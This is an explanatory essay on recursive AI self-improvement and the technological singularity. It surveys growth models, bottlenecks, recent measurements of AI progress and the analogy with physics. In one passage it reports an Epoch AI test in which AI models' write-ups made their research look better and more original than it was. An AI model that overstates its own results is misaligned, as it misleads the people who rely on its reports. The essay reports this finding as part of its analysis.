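In a 2019 essay, the blogger Scott Alexander argued that the slowdown in population growth had also cancelled the singularity in the economy. The world economy's doubling time had been getting shorter for thousands of years, but it stopped shortening around 1960, about when population growth left its hyperbolic path.

In Alexander's explanation, extra output used to feed extra people, some of whom had new ideas that raised output further. This feedback broke when families stopped growing with their incomes, and the extra output went into higher living standards and machines instead. A tractor can do the work of many farmhands, but it can't come up with new ideas. Without a rapid increase in the number of inventors, growth continued at a fairly steady rate instead of accelerating.

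The timing is a problem for this argument, because a child not born in 1965 would not have invented anything until the 1980s or later. Alexander answers that most inventions come from a few advanced countries, where population growth slowed earlier. Davidson (2021) offers some support in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*. Income per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for about 150 years, even though world output accelerated over the past 10,000 years, and Davidson argues that falling birth rates help explain both facts.

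The number of researchers has also risen faster than the population, as more people have gone to university. By itself, that should have sped up progress. Alexander suggests that new ideas have also become harder to find, so the additional researchers have only kept growth steady. If so, slower population growth is one cause of the break, and it is hard to say how much each cause contributed.

According to Alexander, the acceleration could resume if money could once again buy a rapidly growing number of inventors, such as AI systems that do research.

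## Models in which AI speeds up its own progress

If AI systems take over improving AI, each improvement could bring the next one sooner. In the standard model, progress becomes infinite in a finite time if the supply of AI researchers grows fast enough to outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. Hardly anyone who uses the model expects this, because it leaves out effects that would slow the growth before then. Measurements from 2026 show that AI progress has sped up, but they don't show how long the speed-up will last.

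### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) quotes Good's conclusion that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

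AI can keep improving itself without its capability ever becoming infinite. If each new machine's improvement over the last is half the size of the previous improvement, the improvements never end, but they add up to only twice the first one.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularized the word "singularity". In a 1993 essay he predicted that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that human forecasts would stop working at that point. *The Singularity* (Brand, 1999) traces the idea to Vinge's stories of the 1980s, whose characters use the word for "a place where extrapolation breaks down". Vinge's claim is about foresight, and a single machine much cleverer than people could make their forecasts fail even if it never improved itself.

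The inventor Ray Kurzweil based his prediction of a singularity on the growth of computing power. In a 2001 essay, he argued that this growth is exponential and that its rate is rising. In a 2005 book, he predicted the singularity for 2045 and described it as a time when technology changes so fast that it permanently transforms human life. He added that the growth rates would be extremely large but finite.

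None of these three claims needs a quantity to become infinite.

### Moravec's equations

The roboticist Hans Moravec did derive an infinity, in a 1999 exchange with Vinge and Kurzweil. Let W be the world's knowledge and V the speed of its computers. Moravec assumed that each extra unit of knowledge multiplies the speed by the same factor, so V = e^W. While people do the research, knowledge grows at a steady rate and computer speed grows exponentially, as it had for decades. Once computers do the research, knowledge grows in proportion to their speed, so dW/dt = V. Combining the two equations gives

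dV/dt = V × dW/dt = V²,

which is the equation for hyperbolic growth from the first chapter.

Suppose computers take over research and their speed first doubles after 18 months. They then do research twice as fast, so the next doubling takes nine months and the one after that four and a half. The endless series of doublings takes three years in total, at which point the speed is infinite and the curve of knowledge is vertical.

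The result depends on how knowledge affects computing speed. In the equations Kurzweil published in 2001, speed is proportional to knowledge, so both grow exponentially. He then let spending on computers grow exponentially too, which produces an exponential of an exponential that is still finite on every date. Knowledge has no agreed unit, so nobody can measure which assumption about its effect on speed is closer to the truth.

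### The research-feedback model

Recent work mostly starts from a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. It describes the level of technology, A, and the amount of research effort, R:

dA/dt = cR^λ A^(1 − β),

where c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) is usually at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time get in each other's way and duplicate work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a constant number of researchers and a positive β, the growth rate of A falls as A rises. If the number of researchers grows exponentially, A eventually grows exponentially too, at λ/β times their growth rate.

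Ord explains how AI changes this. Let A be the efficiency with which AI uses computing power. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so if AI does all the research, R is proportional to A. The equation becomes

dA/dt = kA^(1 + λ − β),

where k is a new constant. The growth rate of A is now kA^(λ − β). It rises as A rises if λ is greater than β, stays constant if they are equal, and falls if λ is smaller.

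In one case, λ − β is 0.2 and A starts out growing at a rate of 0.7 a year, so it doubles about once a year at first. The growth rate g follows dg/dt = 0.2g². This is hyperbolic growth again, so both g and A become infinite after 1/(0.2 × 0.7) years, or about 7.1 years. The table compares this case with two others that start at the same rate. Each entry is the factor by which A has grown.

| Year | λ − β = 0.2 | λ − β = 0 | λ − β = −0.2 |
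|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 5.2 | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 61 | 16 | 9 |
| 6 | 9,500 | 67 | 21 |
| 7 | 310 million | 130 | 30 |
| 7.1 | infinite | 150 | 32 |

AI does all the research in all three columns, yet progress slows down in the last one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) argues against Good that even if an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, no explosion would follow if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fast enough.

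An infinite A would mean that one chip could run infinitely many AI researchers. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this. He also notes that the model describes an increase in the number of AI workers, not in their intelligence, so it is not really a model of an intelligence explosion.

### Acceleration without an infinity

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish two ideas that people often confuse. They call growth a "self-sustaining acceleration" if its rate rises with A while outside inputs, such as human labour and computing power, stay fixed. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that become infinite in a finite time. In the Jones model the two occur together, but Ord shows that this happens because the model uses powers of A.

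If dA/dt = f(A), the time A needs to climb from its starting value A₀ to infinity is

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity.

For the worked case, f(A) is 0.7A^1.2 with A₀ equal to 1, and the integral comes to the same 7.1 years. For f(A) = A ln A, the logarithmic case from the first chapter, the integral is infinite, so A stays finite at every date. Ord gives an endless family of such equations. In the next one, f(A) = A ln A ln(ln A), A grows even faster but also stays finite at every date. So even knowing that AI progress will keep accelerating is not enough to conclude that it will reach infinity at a finite date.

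### Harder ideas

The Jones model already allows for ideas getting harder to find, and whether this prevents an infinity depends on how much harder they get. In a 2020 paper, the economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors estimated that the research effort behind the steady doubling of transistors on a chip had grown 18-fold since the early 1970s. That is about 7% a year, while the number of transistors grew by about 35% a year. Dividing the second rate by the first gives an estimate of about 5 for λ/β. Ideas did get harder to find, but the model would still give an infinity if better chips had supplied all the research effort.

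Researchers estimate the same ratio for AI by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. A ratio above 1 implies an explosion. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses an error in this method. Some algorithms help more in larger training runs, and companies have kept making their runs larger, so part of the measured gain comes from extra computing power. In Davidson's invented example, a year's new algorithms look about 3.3 times as efficient as the old ones, but only 2.5 times as efficient at the earlier level of computing power.

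Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, considers the effect small. But in this example it lowers the growth rate by about a quarter, which would reduce an estimated ratio of 1.2 to 0.9, below the threshold.

### Computing power and experiments

AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Suppose that λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, so the difference is still 0.2, but research effort R now depends equally on labour and computing power for experiments. If the computing power is fixed, doubling the labour raises R by only 41%. This has the same effect as halving λ to 0.35, which is less than β, so A no longer becomes infinite in a finite time. After seven years A has grown about 40-fold instead of 310 million-fold. If labour can't replace experiments at all, R stays constant and A grows only about 12-fold.

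How well labour can replace computing power is therefore a central question, and the evidence is poor. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their results implied that labour can easily replace computing power in one version of their model, but not in the version that accounted for the growing computing power needed for experiments on the most advanced AI models.

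Computing power is currently growing. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that new AI computing capacity doubles every nine months. In the example above, exponential growth in computing power would keep A growing exponentially, perhaps very fast, without reaching infinity. Cunningham and colleagues add that better AI could raise economic output and so help pay for more chips, making computing power part of the feedback. Shortages of electricity or money could still limit the growth in computing power.

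Experiments take time as well. Ord uses "generation time" for the time from one AI system to the better one it helps to build. If this time can't fall below some minimum, A stays finite, like output in Roodman's example in the previous chapter. With a minimum of three months, at most 28 generations fit into seven years. A can become infinite only if the generation time shrinks rapidly toward zero. In that case, the improvements don't need to grow from one generation to the next. In Moravec's equations, every doubling of speed adds the same amount of knowledge, but knowledge still becomes infinite because the doublings come ever faster.

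### Tasks that AI can't do

Suppose people must do a tenth of the work in a research project because AI can't, and the rest can't go ahead without that tenth. The project can then finish at most ten times faster, however fast AI does the rest. If AI learns to do more and people's share falls to a hundredth, the limit rises to a hundred times faster, and it disappears only if that share falls to zero.

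Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to the whole economy in 2017. They showed that full automation of research could in principle make output infinite in finite time. They also argued that if some essential tasks are hard to improve, those tasks will determine the rate of growth, however good machines become at everything else.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) makes a related criticism of the standard model, in which enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. This implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model. The paper calls this implausible. It separates gains in efficiency, which are like hiring more students because they only add research on tasks AI can already do, from gains in capability, which increase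 the share of tasks AI can do at all.

### A ceiling

A fixed stock of chips can run only a finite number of different programs, and the best of these sets the maximum efficiency for those chips. Near a maximum, hyperbolic growth bends into an S-shaped curve, as population does in the Verhulst correction of the previous chapter. Ord points out that the maximum might be many orders of magnitude above the present level. The hyperbolic model would then hold only for a short time but cover a very large range of capabilities, which he would count as a success for the model.

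### How fast AI is improving

In November 2026, OpenAI published a record of how well its models predict text after pretraining, the stage in which they learn from a large body of text. The company tested 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. The score, called loss, is lower when a model gives higher probability to the text that comes next. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a report for the AI evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to the scores. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

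Neither line reaches infinity. Loss can't become infinite by improving, because improvement lowers it towards a minimum of zero. No model can reach zero, because none can predict every line of code perfectly.

The change may also be a one-time catch-up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released the results of two years' research at once. The scores fit this account, since they hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. He also reports Ord's concern that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it, but doubts this himself.

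Other measures don't show the same break. The Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026) says that the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and METR's index both stayed on their earlier trends. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer answers.

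METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. METR researchers record how long people take to complete each of a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then find the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on an earlier update, reports that METR first found that horizons doubled every seven months, but that those of models released since 2024 had doubled about every three and a half months. At the faster pace, a one-hour horizon would grow to about ten hours in a year and a hundred hours in two years.

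METR's latest update, from November 2026, added much longer tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. That growth would reach infinity only if the doubling time kept shrinking, and one drop from seven months to three and a half doesn't show that it will.

### Whether AI is causing the acceleration

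An acceleration is evidence of feedback only if AI is causing it. In autumn 2026, METR studied this question inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast over the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and that METR thought AI was probably the main reason the faster pace continued. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times for this speed-up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

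Cotra argues that researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Progress also comes from computing power, so better algorithms would have to arrive two to three times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so Cotra guesses that the factor is now about ten. Anthropic's staff informally put it at about twelve. If AI continues to speed up its own improvement, Cotra's simplest extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

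Cunningham and colleagues published a smaller estimate in September 2026, before METR's study. In their model, acceleration sustains itself if each extra point on the Epoch index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They calculated a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. They add that the figure has been rising and could pass the threshold soon.

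In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist proposes that a new training method, rather than feedback from AI, caused the speedup. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began to train models to reason at length. AI agents were then too weak to have caused the change. Anthropic's progress also doubled in speed once, in late 2025, and it may have adopted the same method later than OpenAI. A new method speeds up progress once, while feedback should keep speeding it up, but one year of data after the change is too little to tell which occurred.

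### Whether AI can do the research

The infinity in the model depends on AI doing the research itself. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tested whether AI can do this. It asked two AI models to rediscover a training technique, invented by humans, in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither had seen the paper about the technique. Each received 3,000 hours of processor time to find a technique of its own that would beat an existing method.

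Claude Fable 5 produced no real improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gain, or 15% after Epoch allowed for how much the model's method slowed training. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from lucky results, and their write-ups made the work look better and more original than it was. Newer models that probably knew the paper from their training did better but still didn't match the human technique.

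The test covers only one invention, and Owen and Bye stress that models are improving quickly. In its November update, METR found a similar weakness in judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. The *Technical primer* published on 30 November 2026 by the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, says that people still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue. Such decisions could limit the whole process if AI doesn't learn to make them.

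### Why the data can't show where the curve is going

After one year, the three curves in the table above reach 2.1, 2.0 and 1.9. Measurements of AI progress aren't precise enough to distinguish these values, even though one curve reaches infinity six years later and another is already slowing down.

More precise measurements wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose that A follows the curve with the infinity, except that it has a ceiling at a million times its starting value:

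dA/dt = 0.7A^1.2 × (1 − A/1,000,000).

After four years, this curve differs from the one without a ceiling by less than a hundredth of a percent. After six years, they are about 1% apart. After seven, the curve without a ceiling has reached 310 million, while this one is just under a million. A similar curve can be constructed for any finite set of measurements, because an omitted effect can be too small to detect in any of them and still dominate later.

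Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve, including a hyperbola that becomes infinite on a definite date, to four measures of AI progress. It fitted each curve to the earlier data and tested how well the curve predicted the following six months. Three of the measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, had clearly accelerated. The best description was a pair of straight lines, one for models that reason at length and one for models that don't, with the first rising two to three times as fast. For each of these measures, several curves that bend upward did about as well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a precise growth rate.

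The shape of a curve also depends on the scale. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a forum post, points out that measures of AI ability have no natural unit. A rise in the chance of winning a contest from 50% to 73% need not be the same amount of progress as a rise from 73% to 88%. A time horizon can become infinite, but a score capped at 100% can't, whatever happens to the underlying ability.

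Waiting can rule out a particular date, as it did for von Foerster's formula. To learn more before that date, researchers have to measure the causes of progress, such as how well AI labour replaces computing power. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, argue that the debate rests on weak data and that experiments are the best way to improve it. A company could, for example, give similar research teams different amounts of computing power and compare how much each achieves.

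## Whether the lesson from physics applies to technological growth

Some writers argue that there will be no technological singularity because the infinities in physics equations don't occur in nature. This is a good reason to doubt that any technology will become infinitely powerful, but it doesn't show how far growth would go before something stopped it, so it gives no reason to expect slow progress.

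### The argument and its versions

When an equation in physics gives an infinite answer, it has usually left something out. The argument is that the same must be true of equations for technological growth that reach infinity on a definite date, so growth will never become infinite.

The astrophysicist Piet Hut (2017), in *Singularities as Hints, Unrelated to Reality*, says predictions of a technological singularity are as wrong as predictions of singularities in physics. Whenever a prediction leads to division by zero, he writes, "we can be sure that new laws or regularities will set in". Hartsfield (2013), in *There Will Be No Technological Singularity*, gives the example of humming the note at which a bare-walled room resonates. The simplest formula predicts that the vibration will grow until it tears the walls apart, but real rooms survive because the walls and the air absorb energy. The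 physicist Christopher Baird (2013), in *When will the technological singularity occur?*, describes a bridge that the wind shakes at its natural frequency. The swings grow exponentially, and if this continued the bridge would stretch to the moon, but it breaks long before that.

Hut, Hartsfield and Baird all apply the argument to exponential growth, such as the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. But an exponential is finite at every date, so it has no infinity to remove. Exponential growth does usually end, when food, money or materials run out, but that is a separate claim and needs evidence about the particular resource.

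The computer scientist Ed Felten avoids this mistake in Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*. He argues only against a literal singularity, in which machine intelligence improves infinitely fast. That would require doubling times to shrink to zero, and Felten knows of no theoretical reason to expect this. There is such a reason in the research-feedback models of the previous chapter, although hardly anyone who uses them expects a literal infinity. Felten leaves other meanings of "singularity" for later posts.

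### What the argument rules out

Even Kurzweil, the best-known believer in a technological singularity, accepts that nothing will become infinite. His *Epilogue* (2005) to *The Singularity Is Near* estimates that the whole universe could support about 10⁹⁰ calculations per second.

Some growth models reach infinity on a particular date. Ord suggests reading such an infinity as physicists often do, as a sign that some effect missing from the model must take over before that date. The effect missing from von Foerster's population formula was the fall in birth rates, which took over about fifty years before the date the formula gave.

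Including the missing effect doesn't necessarily make the outcome milder. Baird's bridge never reaches the moon, but it still collapses. The usual equations for the neck of a breaking drop leave out the random motion of molecules, and that motion makes the neck thin faster.

A formula can contain an infinity and still be accurate over a wide range. Richard Jones, at Soft Machines, gives an example from his own field. The physicist Sam Edwards described polymers, long chain molecules, as threads that wiggle at every scale. His theory produces infinities because it ignores the fact that real polymers stop wiggling at the size of an atom, but it works very well at larger scales. "I know there are atoms down there, but I don't care", Edwards said. A growth formula could likewise be right about a great deal of growth and wrong only near the end.

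### Christiano's reply to Felten

Felten writes that virtually nothing in nature or human affairs grows faster than exponentially. One counterexample from physics is the pressure in the neck of a drop, which grows faster than exponentially until the neck is about a nanometre thick. In a comment under Felten's post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave another counterexample, the world's population, whose growth rate rose from 0.001% a year to 0.01%, then to 0.1% and then to 1%. Roodman's summary of his work for Open Philanthropy describes the same pattern in world output, which doubled between 2000 and 2019, a pace unthinkable in the Middle Ages.

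Christiano agrees that growth rates can't rise forever, and he expects progress to slow even before it reaches any fundamental limit. For him, the question is whether technology has already reached its limits or still leaves room for growth of 10% or even 100% a year. He thinks most people would call a very large increase in the growth rate a singularity. At 10% a year the world economy would double about every seven years, and at 100% it would double every year. Neither rate is infinite, so the argument from physics can't rule out either one.

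Economic history is more relevant, but the evidence is mixed. In *Hyperbolic growth*, Christiano lists how long the world economy took to double. The doubling that ended in 1570 took 600 years. Later ones took 200, 100 and 40 years, and the one that ended in 1975 took 15. The next took 20, so growth had stopped accelerating. Christiano still expected the acceleration to resume eventually, with doublings of 10, 5, 2 and 1 years, but he had little idea whether this would start in 2025 or as late as 2075. A reader objected that annual growth had fallen from about 6% in 1965 to 3.5% three doublings later, a fall that seemed unprecedented.

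In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel reports that a growth model may stop predicting hyperbolic growth if researchers use more recent data to estimate one of its key parameters. He concludes that there is less reason to expect an explosion in growth than people might suppose. Davidson, who considers growth of 30% a year, replies to sceptics that 120 years of steady growth isn't enough evidence to rule out another increase in the growth rate.

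### A worked example

Suppose a technology's first doubling takes 4 years, the next takes 2, the next takes 1, and so on. Without a limit, its level becomes infinite after 8 years. The table compares this with growth under three kinds of limit, with each case starting from a level of 1.

| Year | No limit | No doubling takes less than a year | No doubling takes less than a month | Level can't exceed 10 |
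|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 | infinite | 16 | 180 | 10 |
| 9 | none | 32 | 740,000 | 10 |
| 10 | none | 64 | 3 billion | 10 |

If no doubling can take less than a year, growth settles at 100% a year, the higher of Christiano's two figures. If the minimum is a month, the level doubles twelve times a year, which is about 4,000-fold growth. If the level can't exceed 10, growth stops after just over seven years.

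Each limit removes the infinity. The four columns are identical for the first seven years, but by year 10 the limited versions range from 10 to 3 billion.

Whether a tenfold rise in seven years is fast depends on what is growing. According to Christiano's list, the world economy took 55 years, from 1940 to 1995, to grow eightfold, so such a rise would be extraordinary. AI computing capacity has been doubling about every nine months, so the same rise would be a sharp slowdown.

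Jones points out that the industrial revolution was not a singularity, because the pace of change rose and then settled at a higher value. The values in the two middle columns also rise and then settle at a higher level. The industrial revolution still transformed the way most people live.

### What sets the cut-off

The size of a draining vortex's core depends on the viscosity of water, which anyone can measure without a vortex. For a black hole, physicists have to estimate the length at which the terms missing from Einstein's equations become important. Technological growth has no agreed equation from which to calculate a cut-off.

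The ultimate physical limits on computing are too distant to help much. Sandberg (2018), in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, concludes that computers are far slower than physics allows, and that nobody can easily predict or bound the gains from better algorithms. Kurzweil estimates in his epilogue that a one-kilogram computer could in theory be 10¹⁶ times as powerful as all human brains together.

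Suppose the level in the worked example could rise by that factor of 10¹⁶ and no further. With no minimum doubling time, it would reach this ceiling about 25 billionths of a second before the end of year 8. With a minimum of one month, it would reach the ceiling after nearly 12 years, and with a minimum of one year, after about 57. When the ceiling is this high, the minimum doubling time affects the pace of change much more than the ceiling does.

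Technological growth could level off before it reaches the limits set by physics. Ord notes that even the best silicon chip might fall far short of those limits, and that the best neural network might fall far short of the best possible algorithm. Training data may also lack the information that some skills require.

The minimum time is just as uncertain. Ord gives examples of improvements that take seconds, such as changes to the software around a model, months, such as a better way of training it, or decades, such as a new generation of chip-making machines. He expects the quick improvements to run out soon unless the slower ones continue too. He finds it plausible that growth will speed up as AI takes over research, settle into a fast exponential and finally level off. He adds that AI could be dangerous even without such a change in the shape of the curve, for example if it only made progress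 ten times faster.

Hartsfield wrote that computing power would almost certainly level off before it could produce an artificial human mind, because scientists were far from understanding even a worm's brain. This guess about where the cut-off lies doesn't follow from anything about infinities. A reader replied that whether the limit arrives tomorrow or in fifty years "makes a huge difference".

Baird guessed that human intelligence limits technology, arguing that a computer can't do anything new and only does faster what a person could do with a pencil. The Navier–Stokes proof that an AI system found in September 2026 is a clear counterexample.

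### Whether technology is one quantity

The worked example treats technology as a single number. Jones thinks this makes no sense for technological progress in general, because technology isn't one thing. Baird's figures from 2013 show how much the trends differ. The number of transistors on a chip had doubled every two years for forty years, while the height of the tallest building had risen roughly in a straight line. The speed record for aeroplanes had not changed for 37 years. US patents per million people had fallen from 350 a year around 1915 to 250 in 1995, although patents depend on law and business habits as well as on invention.

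Economists can combine different goods into one number by adding up their value, but the result depends on how they value new kinds of goods. Christiano's list includes no bonus for new kinds of goods, and on his figures the doubling of world output that began in 1995 was still unfinished more than twenty years later. A reader cited other figures, in which world output more than doubled from $33 trillion in 1995 to $78 trillion in 2014.

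Whether growth looks linear or exponential also depends on the scale used to measure it, as the previous chapter explained. Ord points out that the ratings of chess programs have risen roughly in a straight line, while their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially.

Some measures can become infinite without anything remarkable happening. One of Ord's examples is how long a machine can work before it makes a mistake. A machine that succeeds at 99% of its tasks makes one mistake in every 100 on average. At 99.9% it makes one in every 1,000, and at 100% the average number of tasks between mistakes is infinite. This means only that the machine is perfectly reliable at those tasks, and it may still be bad at others.

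Ord compares an infinity in an index of technological progress to the coordinate singularity at a black hole's horizon. Physicists can tell that the horizon's singularity comes from the choice of coordinates because the curvature there is finite. Nobody has an equivalent test for technology, so an infinity in one index may reflect how the index is defined more than how the technology is changing.

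### The event horizon as a metaphor

Many people use "technological singularity" to mean a limit to foresight, not an infinity. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, writes that the metaphor refers to the event horizon of a black hole, because people today can't easily see past the changes that much greater intelligence would bring, just as people outside a black hole can't easily see past its horizon. In the chapter published by The Kurzweil Library, *The Singularity Is Near* says that these changes will look like a sudden break in history to people without enhanced minds.

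*The Singularity is Nonsense* criticizes descriptions of this kind for never settling on whether they mean a horizon, which nobody can see past, or a singularity, where things break down. Sabine Hossenfelder objects to the same confusion at Backreaction. If quantum effects removed a black hole's singularity, the horizon would remain and the object would still be a black hole. Crossing the horizon can be uneventful, and the laws of physics still make predictions there. Kurzweil's reply also describes the density at the horizon as large, but in the Schwarzschild metric the space there is empty.

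Hossenfelder traces the technological use of "singularity" to the mathematician John von Neumann. In 1958, his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about accelerating technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Hossenfelder takes "essential" in its mathematical sense, as in the first chapter's example e^(−1/x). She reads von Neumann as describing a failure of prediction rather than an infinity.

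She sees no reason to expect such a failure in principle. In practice, she accepts that people may be unable to predict what an AI will do unless they already have something more powerful than the AI. In her essay for PBS, she attributes this to the limits of the human mind, since no law of nature prevents the prediction.

A black hole's horizon blocks the view of every outside observer, regardless of skill or equipment, whereas a limit on forecasting depends on the forecaster and could move with better methods. The forecasting limit also disappears with time, because anyone alive in 2050 will be able to look back at the technology of the 2040s, while people who stay outside a black hole never find out what happened inside.

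One of Hossenfelder's readers defended the word "singularity" on different grounds, arguing that if an equation for technical progress becomes infinite, the theory behind it has broken down, just as general relativity breaks down inside a black hole. Hossenfelder replied that the theory is simply being used outside the range where it is valid, and that she objected to the word rather than the idea.

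### Why the singularity always seems near

In his Technium essay *The Singularity Is Always Near*, republished twenty years after he wrote it, Kevin Kelly argues that the singularity is an illusion that moves with the observer. On an ordinary chart, exponential growth looks almost vertical at the right-hand edge because the last doubling accounts for half of the final height. If Benjamin Franklin had drawn the chart in 1800, the steep part would have appeared at 1800. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has similarly written of technological progress that "it always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", as quoted by TechRadar.

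Kelly is right about exponential growth, but hyperbolic growth reaches infinity at a fixed date. In the simplest hyperbolic formula, the number of years left until the singularity is 1 divided by the annual growth rate. At a growth rate of 25% a year, there are four years left. A year later the rate is 33%, which leaves three years and gives the same date. If the growth is exponential, the rate after a year is still 25%, so the calculated singularity always stays four years away, as Kelly describes.

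As world population growth has slowed, the date this calculation gives for the infinity has moved further away. The 1968 growth rate of 2.1% a year puts it in about 2016, the 1990 rate of 1.8% in about 2046, and the 2026 rate of 0.8% in about 2151.

Kurzweil agrees with Kelly that exponential growth is smooth and that the singularity is not a single moment, but he argues that smooth growth can have sudden consequences. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 to 80,000 connected computers in a few years, only a few thousand people cared. Ten years later, the network grew at the same percentage rate from 10 million to 80 million, and it changed the world. Such a threshold can have a date, but the date depends on how people use the technology and can't be determined from the growth curve.

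### The case for keeping the metaphor

The event horizon metaphor captures the idea that people could pass a point of no return without noticing. *AI and the doomsday scenario* explains the metaphor this way and reports that Elon Musk has repeatedly said that humanity is on the "event horizon of the singularity". Kelly thinks that people can't perceive a great transition while they are in it. He suggests that language developed so gradually that its first speakers could not have noticed they had begun to talk. *The event horizon is near*, a short blog post, also treats the horizon as a better metaphor than the singularity, because the horizon always seems further down to someone falling in.

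Brand gives another reason the metaphor appeals to people. Fast technical change may pull a society apart, much as a black hole's tidal force stretches a falling body, because some people keep up with each new technology while others fall behind. The tidal force doesn't have to be infinite to do damage.

The comparison with a point of no return is imperfect because the geometry of spacetime makes it impossible to go back from inside a black hole, whereas no known law of nature prevents people from restricting or abandoning a technology. Doing so may still become very difficult once they depend on it.

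It is also hard to tell when anyone has crossed such a point. In June 2025, Altman wrote that humanity was already "past the event horizon". In July 2026, he said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity". Riemer and Peter (2026) reject that claim in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*. Fortune (2026) reports that comments by Altman and Musk have drawn new attention to the term, which was once associated mostly with science fiction. The position of a real event horizon depends on which light will ever escape, so someone falling in can't find it by looking around. If the metaphor is accurate, Altman couldn't have known that humanity had crossed one.
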